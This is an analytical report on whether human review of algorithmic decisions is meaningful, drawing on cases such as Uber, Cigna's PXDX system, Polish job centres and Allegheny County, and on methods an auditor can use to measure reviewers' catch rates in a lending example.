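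A British study gives some evidence about the missing group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first radiologist to read each scan, using 115,973 past mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the radiologist. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the radiologist. These figures aren't comparable with the Swedish ones, because they come from a different system and count cancers over 39 months. The British figures suggest that AI alone can perform comparably to a single radiologist, but not that it can match a radiologist and AI together. The researchers also had to recalibrate the system when they tried it in current clinics.

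How the Swedish trial divided the work may be as important as the AI. A person read every scan, and the AI selected the scans that needed a second reader. *AutoAnalysis* also found better joint results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the link may not be causal. The lender could have one officer read all 3,000 refusals and a second read the 600 borderline ones. At ten minutes per file, this would take 600 hours a month, instead of 1,000 for reading every refusal twice.

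Loan officers have less chance than radiologists to learn from their errors, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later, while a wrong loan refusal usually stays hidden.

### From the laboratory to the loan office

Experiments help isolate causes. Dell'Acqua assigned recruiters to an AI at random, so the difference in effort is unlikely to come from lazier recruiters choosing the better AI. Experimenters also know the right answer, whereas an organisation usually has to pay someone to work it out. Findings about time pressure, effort and the order of information are therefore useful for designing reviews, particularly if they recur in several settings.

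However, researchers often have to simplify the task so that they know the right answer. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged candidates only on mathematical ability, for which survey data provided a true score. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw six characteristics of each applicant and could not ask for a document or hear the applicant's account. These studies may understate how well reviewers catch mistakes, because they remove the information that a person is best placed to find.

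Experiments may also overestimate how well reviewers catch mistakes. The recruiters worked for an hour, while a loan officer might read 36 files a day for years, under a manager who dislikes overrides. People in an experiment also know that someone is studying their decisions. In many experiments, the AI makes mistakes often. Dell'Acqua's two imperfect AIs were wrong about 15% and 25% of the time, and a loan officer who sees a mistake in only one file in a hundred may stop expecting any.

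How often reviewers see AI advice could also affect how much they follow it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to an algorithm the more often its recommendations appear. If real judges behave like this, a trial that shows scores for half the cases would underestimate how much they would follow the algorithm if every case had a score. A lender that pilots a model on a few files each day could likewise underestimate how much its staff would follow the model in full use.

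The causes of missed mistakes therefore generalize to other workplaces better than the measured rates do. In the 2024 meta-analysis, more than 97% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so even a precise average poorly predicts the rate in any one office. A lender can reasonably expect hurried officers to catch fewer mistakes, but it has to measure its own reviews to find out whether they catch 20% or 60%.

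## What human review has looked like in practice

Evidence about human review outside the laboratory comes mainly from lawsuits, leaked company records, regulators' decisions and a few studies of real cases. Several of the reviews were mostly a formality, but in some, people did correct the software.

### Two signatures at Uber

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers. According to *March 2021*, a case summary by the labour research foundation WageIndicator, Uber's risk team had to investigate each driver the software flagged, and two employees had to agree before the company closed the account. In theory this is a strong safeguard, because either employee can keep the account open by disagreeing.

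Four Uber drivers lost their accounts for alleged fraud. Nobody from the company had spoken to them or heard their side, and they went to court for the data and reasoning behind the decisions. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted that a decision by two Uber employees amounted to human intervention.

The appeal court disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said staff in Krakow had investigated each case manually, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

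The two courts considered much the same procedure, but the lower court relied on Uber's description of it, while the appeal court wanted evidence that it worked. A lender that requires two signatures on every refusal should therefore expect to need evidence of what the signatories did, and a policy document will not be enough.

The appeal court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information, as Eurofound notes in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. It ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and roughly how much each had counted. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. The penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

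### Three profiles at Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to decide what kinds of help an unemployed person could apply for. A clerk entered the person's details, then interviewed them using the software. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, says the questions sounded open but had fixed answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. Each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a civil society publication on digital rights, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles.

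The first profile covered 2% of unemployed people, the second 65% and the third 33%. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help.

Clerks could change the profile, but did so in well under 1% of cases. If the example lender's officers changed 1% of its 3,000 refusals, those 30 changes could correct at most 10% of the 300 wrong ones. Nobody knows how many Polish profiles were wrong. Fear of punishment, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority describes among Polish advisers, is a more likely explanation for the low rate of changes than confidence in the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

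That evaluation and complaints by unemployed people under administrative law exposed the problems. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then referred the system to the Constitutional Court, and the government scrapped it. The Commissioner mainly objected that an act of parliament should have set out which data the tool could use. The case therefore ended the profiling but didn't settle whether a clerk who almost never changes a result counts as a human decision-maker.

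### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), which listed the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and marked mismatches for refusal. The technology is much simpler than a credit model, but Cigna's doctors had the same job as the lender's reviewers.

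Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica, which investigated PXDX with The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records, they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

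Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. But it declined to give details and did not answer questions about the figures. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account.

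The costs help explain why Cigna wanted such a system. Former executives said that the usual process for refusing a claim, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money by adding the test. A requirement for real review would therefore have given Cigna a reason to pay these claims, which would have helped patients even if the reviewers had been poor at spotting mistakes.

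The investigation drew on internal documents, former employees and the experience of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. He became suspicious when Cigna sent him a vaguely worded letter refusing to cover a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he needed the test to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% of people with a PXDX refusal to appeal.

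Maryland's insurance regulator said that the system, as reporters described it, raised "some red flags". Patients also brought a class action. A Harvard law professor told The Hospitalist that the patients would probably have a hard time with the case, partly because the Supreme Court had made class actions harder to bring.

### A risk score without a reason

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. A civil servant had to review each flagged application, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that this official received no information about why the score was high.

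Not knowing why an application had received a high score made the officials' job much harder. An official who knows that a missing invoice raised the score can ask for the invoice and close the case. Without a reason, officials have to search the whole application for something wrong, and finding nothing does not prove that the model made a mistake. They also could not see whether nationality had raised the score, so even an official determined to prevent discrimination had little chance of noticing it in a single file.

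The model also adjusted itself with experience, which Amnesty says created a discriminatory loop. Suppose, for example, that two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 50 in each group contain errors. Officials check 400 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, and find errors in 5% of both, so they record 20 errors for the first group and 5 for the second. A model that learns from these totals without allowing for the number of checks will treat the first group as four times as risky. Careful reviewers would not prevent this, because every error they recorded would be real.

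Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair over several years. Some families suffered financial hardship, mental health problems and divorce. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since the authorities also applied very harsh repayment rules. Better-informed reviewers could have cleared more families, but the rest would still have faced the same rules.

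### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily when its systems flagged suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were too low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

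Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many drivers lost income.

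The case started with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the CNIL in 2020. The decision took six years and is still not final. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The 2023 appeal ruling cost Uber far less, but an organisation whose staff click "confirm" can learn more from it, because that court examined a process in which people supposedly took part.

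Other recent cases also concern automated scoring more than the quality of a human check. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three of them:

- In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority found that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22.
- In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.
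- In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before it visited customers' sites.

A Dutch class action could extend Article 22 to the way Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries, argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its summons, that these practices also break the rule. It cites a provisional estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are the claimant's figures, and Uber will presumably contest them. If the claim succeeded, adding a reviewer would hardly be practical, since nobody could study each ride offer while the passenger waited. Uber would have to qualify for an exception or change how it allocates work.

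Regulators are also paying more attention to recruitment. In 2026 the UK's ICO called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in hiring, according to Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen the same subject for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. This scrutiny could expose more nominal human reviews, because many employers have a recruiter click the final rejection.

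Large fines may overstate how much enforcement has achieved. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by regulators.

### Why failures are easier to find

Successful reviews rarely attract attention. The drivers who lost their income and the patient with a suspicious letter had good reason to complain, but when a loan officer corrects a wrong refusal before it goes out, the applicant gets the loan and never hears about the mistake. The lender also has little reason to publicise its model's mistake.

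Reported cases are useful for learning how reviews fail, but they can't show how often they do. Suppose 100 lenders review their refusals, 90 of them properly and 10 by rubber-stamping. If journalists and courts expose five of the ten, and nobody writes about the 90, every published case will be a failure even though only a tenth of the lenders are at fault.

Many failures also stay hidden, like those of the other five lenders in this example. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could insist that a person be involved when software makes a decision about them. People who don't know they were entitled to a review are unlikely to complain that it was a sham.

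Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying all the decisions in one office, good and bad. Two American studies come close, though both depended on public bodies that kept good records.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score to help staff on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The software used records on welfare, criminal justice and health to predict whether a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another report, and gave each call a score from 1 to 20.

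Staff had to weigh the score against what the caller said and the county's own records. If the predicted risk of removal from home was especially high, the screen marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

A technical fault then caused the software to calculate some scores from wrong data, often by reading a zero where the records showed something else. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compared the scores shown on the screen with those the software should have produced. The researchers could do this because the county was open about the fault, which it has since fixed. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate.

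| What the screen showed | Whether it was right | Calls investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation | All such calls | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |

Staff did not just follow the score. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated about twice as often as they did for other calls with a similar displayed score. They appear to have been right to do so, because more than half of the families they investigated in this group went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated after a score of 11 to 15.

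Staff were less successful at clearing families whom the software had wrongly flagged. They still investigated 57% of calls wrongly labelled mandatory, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory calls. In lending, the closest equivalent to these families is the 300 people wrongly refused a loan. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the scoring errors were small and the caller may have given staff a good reason to investigate anyway. Still, the study is better evidence that people can notice a danger the software missed than that they can reject a false alarm.

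De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records helped, because staff could see the correct history when the software had used a zero. The staff had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, and people hired later might rely on the score more. The researchers could not test these explanations because they were analysing past decisions and could not change one condition at a time.

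### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large US city who decide whether to keep defendants in jail before trial. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judge made the final decision and could consider information the algorithm did not use, such as a defendant's mental health.

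Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study.

To measure whether this helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit another offence, a misconduct rate of 20%. The fair comparison is with the 80 defendants the algorithm rates least risky. If 14 of those would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is 17.5%, so the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. Without this adjustment, a judge could look more skilled just by releasing fewer people.

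The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate what the detained defendants would have done from how similar defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them.

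The misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience, overrode the algorithm about equally often, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used the extra information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

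The study judged bail decisions by missed court dates and new arrests. This was close to the standard judges had to apply, since the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers used other definitions of misconduct. These measures leave out other things that matter in a bail decision, such as keeping a parent at home, which a judge might reasonably want to do. The study also offers little evidence on whether defendants value being heard by a person.

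The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers had different tasks. In Allegheny County, the software had used wrong data, and staff could find the right data in the records. The judges were trying to improve on predictions based on mostly sound data, which is much harder. A loan officer has both tasks. Noticing that software has read €2,900 as €1,900 is like the work of the Allegheny staff, while judging whether an applicant with two missed payments will repay is like the work of the judges. The lender has more reason to trust its officers when they correct facts than when they guess who will default.

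### Time, information, authority and penalties

Lack of time is the easiest cause to document. At ten minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 50,000 hours, so no doctor could have read the files at the pace in the company's records. Time was also short for cases that needed more individual attention. A later ProPublica investigation, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes dashboards that allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Colleagues told Debby Day, a Cigna reviewer, that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

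Reviewers also often lacked information, and some kinds mattered more than others. Officials in the Dutch benefits affair and hotline staff in Allegheny County both saw a score without an explanation. The hotline staff could still form their own view, because they had a caller's account and records they knew how to read. An explanation might have helped them find the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that it might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. If a lender can improve only one thing, access to the applicant's documents is probably a better choice than a more detailed explanation of the score.

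Reviewers more often had authority only on paper than no authority at all. Either of Uber's two employees could formally block a deactivation, and Polish clerks could formally change a profile. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" call uninvestigated, yet they left about a third of these calls uninvestigated. Formal permission seems to matter less than whether staff expect their managers to support them. Even real authority is not enough, since the bail judges had plenty and most used it badly.

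Penalties for disagreeing can be explicit or built into how managers measure work. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, and the later investigation reports that the company threatened to dismiss Day over her slow pace. A doctor who stopped to read a file would have fallen behind on a measure that did not reflect whether the refusal was right.

A recommendation can create a similar pressure without any threat from a manager. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the judge's own risk in making a decision. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice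 if the person commits another crime, but a judge who releases someone against it can't. Loan officers who override a recommended refusal are exposed in the same way.

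## Testing whether a review is meaningful

An auditor, regulator or court has to judge a human review from the outside, often years after the officers closed the files. The organisation will usually have a policy describing a careful process, and its staff may believe they follow it, but a court may require more than that, as one did in Uber's case in Amsterdam.

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. In 2025 it reported that people intervened in the use of more than three quarters of them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) did not accept this as proof that the intervention was meaningful. It told the administration to assess whether it was, and to send a plan by 1 December. In its response, the Belastingdienst summarised the concern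 as being that meaningful intervention was sometimes missing, or that it could not yet show the intervention was meaningful.

Interviews with managers have the same weakness. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of Dutch public bodies, nearly all the organisations regarded human intervention as a given. One interviewee pointed out that it can consist of initialling a file and doing what the computer decided. The study did not examine how staff used the tools in practice, so it can't show how common this is.

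### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. Or the auditor can test the overseers by having them work with the system for a set time and measuring whether they notice and override wrong outputs.

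Checklists take little effort, but an organisation could tick every box while its reviewers catch no errors. Tests measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they require people who know how to run such studies, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear answer. It would be safer to use a checklist only to identify inadequate reviews, not to show that a review is meaningful. If the example lender's officers have no override button, the auditor can fail the review without a test, but if they have one, the auditor still needs to find out whether they use it well.

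Regulators' tools include both approaches. The EDPS's 2026 self-assessment checklist, which is not a formal compliance test, covers whether organisations measure error detection and overrides and report the results to management. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's ICO expects a written test plan that sets the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

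An auditor can collect six main kinds of evidence, and an organisation can game each of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether officers had time to read the file | Leave files open, or report only an average |
| Documents opened | Whether the officer could have seen the mistake | Open and close every document, or have software do it |
| Recorded reasons | Whether the officer considered this applicant | Paste standard text, or have a language model write the note |
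| Override rate by reviewer | Who never disagrees, and the most mistakes they can have caught | Give officers a quota of overrides |
| Outcomes on appeal | Mistakes that got past the review | Make appeals difficult, or let the same officer decide them |
| Planted cases | The share of known mistakes that officers catch | Plant easy mistakes, or warn the officers |

### Time, documents and reasons

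A very short review time can rule out a real review, as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds did, but a long one doesn't prove that a review took place. An average can also hide short reviews. If the lender's officers spend three minutes on each of 2,400 refusals and 38 minutes on each of the other 600, the average is ten minutes, although four out of five applicants got three. That may be a sensible use of time, or it may mean that officers barely look at most files. The auditor should ask for the time spent on every file and look at what officers did in the short reviews.

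A record of which documents each officer opened helps an auditor test whether the review was meaningful. An officer who confirmed a refusal without opening the applicant's payslip cannot have noticed that the software misread it, however long the case file stayed on the screen. Officers who know that the lender counts opened documents may click through all of them, so the auditor should also check how long each document stayed open.

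Written reasons are harder to fake convincingly if someone checks them. Reviewers should give reasons when they confirm the model's output as well as when they override it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, so that an auditor can check both kinds of decision. The auditor could take 50 notes and compare each with the documents it cites. If a note mentions two missed payments but the bank statements show one, the reviewer probably copied the model's reason.

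The auditor also needs to know what the officer saw when making the decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI. It asks whether, six months later, the organisation could show what was on the clinician's screen, including the confidence score, and which version of the model made the recommendation. A lender that redesigns its review screen every few months should keep the old versions of the screen. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an officer missed a warning or was never shown one.

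### The most mistakes that reviewers can have caught

An override rate can't show how many mistakes reviewers caught, but it does set an upper limit. Suppose officers review *N* refusals, of which *E* are wrong. They override *O* refusals, and *C* of those overrides correct a wrong refusal. Every correction is an override, so *C* cannot be larger than *O*. Dividing both by *E* gives *C/E* ≤ *O/E*, and *O/E* is the same as (*O/N*) ÷ (*E/N*). In words:

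catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ the AI's error rate

Suppose the lender's officers override 30 of 3,000 refusals, a rate of 1%. Since the model is wrong in 10% of its refusals, the officers catch at most 30 of its 300 mistakes, and at least 270 people are still wrongly refused. The auditor can work this out without reading any of the 30 overridden files.

The auditor does need an error rate, which the lender is unlikely to know exactly. A random sample of 300 refusals containing 30 mistakes would put the error rate between about 7% and 13%, so the limit on the catch rate would still be poor, between 8% and 14%.

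If the lender disputes the estimate, the auditor can work backwards from the override rate. Officers who override 1% of refusals can catch half of the model's mistakes only if no more than 2% of its refusals are wrong. The lender then has to show that its model is that accurate. The same would apply to the Polish job centres, where clerks changed well under 1% of profiles.

The limit is more informative when calculated separately for each officer. Suppose four officers each review 750 shuffled files, of which about 75 are wrong refusals, and one officer makes all 30 overrides. That officer may have caught up to 40% of the wrong refusals in their files. The other three caught none, so 2,250 applicants had a reviewer who never changed a decision. Some of those applicants could argue that their refusals were solely automated, even though the lender's review changed some other results.

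### Why a healthy override rate proves little

A higher override rate raises the limit on the catch rate, but the officers' actual catch rate may still be far below it. If they catch 30% of the 300 wrong refusals (90) and also overturn 5% of the 2,700 correct ones (135), they make 225 overrides, a rate of 7.5%. At that override rate, the formula would allow a catch rate of up to 75%. Total errors rise from 300 to 345, because 210 wrong refusals remain and the officers add 135 wrong approvals. The override rate would still look reasonable for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

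*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

A simple test is whether most overrides are right. Each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so total errors fall only if more than half are correct. In the example, 90 of the 225 overrides are correct, or 40%. The officers have some skill, since random overrides would be right only 10% of the time, but not enough to reduce total errors.

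The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, though. The review prevents 90 wrong refusals but adds 135 wrong approvals. If a wrong refusal does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong approval, the review is worthwhile even though total errors rise. That might well be true for a family that loses a home because of a misread payslip, but probably not for someone refused a loan for a new television. Some wrong approvals also harm the borrower, who ends up with a debt they can't repay. The auditor should report the two kinds of error separately, because adding them together hides a judgment about whose losses matter.

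To find the actual catch rate, someone has to reread files that officers confirmed as well as those they overrode. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs and wants the sample to include different outcomes. A 10% sample of the lender's refusals would be about 300 files, which would take 50 hours to reread at ten minutes each.

In the example of the lender with 30 overrides, an experienced officer rereads 300 of the 2,970 confirmed refusals, without seeing the original officer's notes, and finds 27 that should have been approvals. That is 9%, which suggests about 267 uncorrected mistakes among all the confirmed refusals. If all 30 overrides were right, the officers caught 30 of about 297 mistakes, or 10%. This is the most direct measure of whether a review works, and it uses real mistakes.

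### What appeals leave out

Appeals give the auditor cases that someone has already examined twice. If the lender reverses many refusals on appeal because of mistakes that were evident from the original file, such as a misread payslip, the first officers should have caught them. A reversal based on a new document from the applicant is much weaker evidence about the first review.

The number of appeals is a poor measure of whether review is meaningful. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not appeal because they don't know how, or because they fear it will count against them. If appeals to a lender fall from 300 a month to 50, its reviews may have improved, or it may have moved the appeal form to a page that is hard to find. The paper suggests testing whether people can use the procedure, and looking at how long appeals take, how many succeed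 and whether the same problems recur. It also recommends that auditors check that a different person decides the appeal.

A low success rate can be equally misleading. If the officer who refused a loan also hears the appeal, they can grant it only by admitting a mistake. An auditor could have someone else reread a sample of rejected appeals, along with some refusals that nobody challenged.

### Planting known mistakes

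The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests what it calls mystery shopping, in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The ICO lists a similar exercise as an option. The lender could create an application from an invented person with an income of €2,900, have the software record €1,900, and put the resulting refusal in an officer's queue. The test harms nobody because the applicant is invented, but it takes officers' time, almost 17 hours for 100 planted files at ten minutes each.

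Suppose the officers catch 30 out of 100 planted mistakes. The best estimate of their catch rate is 30%, but another 100 files might have given a different result. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 30% gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 22% to 40%. If the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, the officers probably catch between 66 and 120 of the 300 wrong refusals each month.

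That is precise enough to show that the team misses most mistakes, but not to rank its officers. If each of the four gets 25 planted files, one might catch 5 and another 10. Their intervals would be about 9% to 39% and 23% to 59%, which overlap considerably. A manager who disciplined the first officer on this evidence could be punishing them for bad luck. Planting four times as many files would only halve the width of the whole team's interval, which would then run from about 26% to 35%.

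The lender should also plant correct refusals, because an officer who approved everybody would catch every planted mistake. It needs to plant more of these than mistakes. If officers wrongly overturn 5 out of 100 correct refusals, the confidence interval for their error rate is about 2% to 11%. With 2,700 real correct refusals a month, that is about 60 to 300 wrong approvals, so the lender still wouldn't know whether the review reduced total errors.

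The kind of mistakes planted in a test matters as much as the number. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that stricter security settings made a face recognition system produce fewer false matches, but that the remaining ones were harder for reviewers to spot. A new model at the lender could likewise leave officers with subtler mistakes to catch. If it no longer misreads payslips, a test full of misread payslips will make the officers look better at catching its mistakes than they are. The planted files should copy mistakes that the current model makes, including subtle ones.

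An auditor can check whether planted mistakes are a fair test by comparing how often reviewers miss them with how often they miss the AI's own mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio of this kind for software security, where one AI may check code written by another. Suppose a lender's loan officers miss 70% of planted mistakes, and rereading real files shows that they miss 84% of the model's. The ratio is 84 ÷ 70, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 may mean that the officers share a blind spot with the model, such as a distrust of irregular incomes, or that the planted mistakes are too easy. Either way, the lender should not assume that the officers catch 30% of the model's mistakes, as they did with the planted ones.

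Officers who know they are taking a test will probably try harder. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, reports that most independent evaluations of oversight take place under simulated conditions. Planting test files in the normal queue over several weeks partly avoids this problem. The lender should tell its officers that it runs such tests, without saying when, and explain how it uses the results, so that they don't become afraid to question the model.

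### When nobody knows the right answer

Many loan decisions have no obvious right answer, unlike the reading of a payslip. Nobody will find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and two competent officers may disagree about someone with a good income and two missed payments. Research faces the same difficulty. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, counts an output as correct if it matches a label chosen by a person, and acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong.

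Langer and colleagues note that the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so an auditor should state which definition a test uses instead of presenting the result as a measure of fairness in general.

For loans, the auditor could ask three experienced officers to read each sampled file independently, without seeing the model's score or the original decision. Suppose they read 300 of the 2,970 confirmed refusals. All three would approve 18 and refuse 255, and they disagree about the other 27. The share of wrong refusals is then between 6%, if none of the disputed cases counts, and 15%, if they all do, which means about 178 to 446 uncorrected mistakes. If the original officers' 30 overrides were all right, they caught between 6% and 14% of the mistakes. The review looks weak however the disputed files are counted, though sampling error would widen the range somewhat.

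Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence of meaningful review than it seems, because reviewers can often agree by chance. The EDPS recommends recording how often they agree, but two officers who each confirmed a random 95% of refusals would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). An auditor should subtract chance agreement before relying on the figure.

The lender can also measure how much the AI influences reviewers without knowing who is right. It could randomly split 400 files that the model would refuse, showing officers the recommendation for half and hiding it for the other half. It would mix in files that the model would approve, so that officers can't guess the hidden recommendations. If officers refuse 98% of the files shown with the recommendation and 80% of those shown without it, the recommendation raises the refusal rate by roughly 18 percentage points. Officers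 may be right to follow it, since it may reflect useful information, but the lender should be able to explain why it changes so many decisions.

Some Dutch public bodies already check randomly chosen cases, which is part of what such a test needs. In the study of risk-selection tools, one organisation adds randomly chosen clients to its advisers' lists without telling the advisers which clients these are or showing them any scores. Another interviewee valued random checks because staff who see only offenders start to believe that people in general tend to break the rules.

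What the auditor has to prove depends on the law. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the auditor must show whether a person really took part in the decision. A loan officer who studies the file and reaches the wrong conclusion has still taken part, so a court can rely on the time the officer spent, the documents they consulted and the reasons they gave, without deciding whether the applicant deserved the loan. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and aims to prevent or minimise risks, so once it applies, evidence about the mistakes reviewers catch should carry more weight.

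### Where a pass mark would come from

None of the official guidance sets a minimum catch rate. The ICO expects organisations to choose their own target accuracy and tolerance, which at least makes them record the numbers before they see the results. But a lender that chooses its own target has a reason to choose an easy one. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations can justify in hindsight whatever they did as the best possible option. They also worry that small businesses may avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires.

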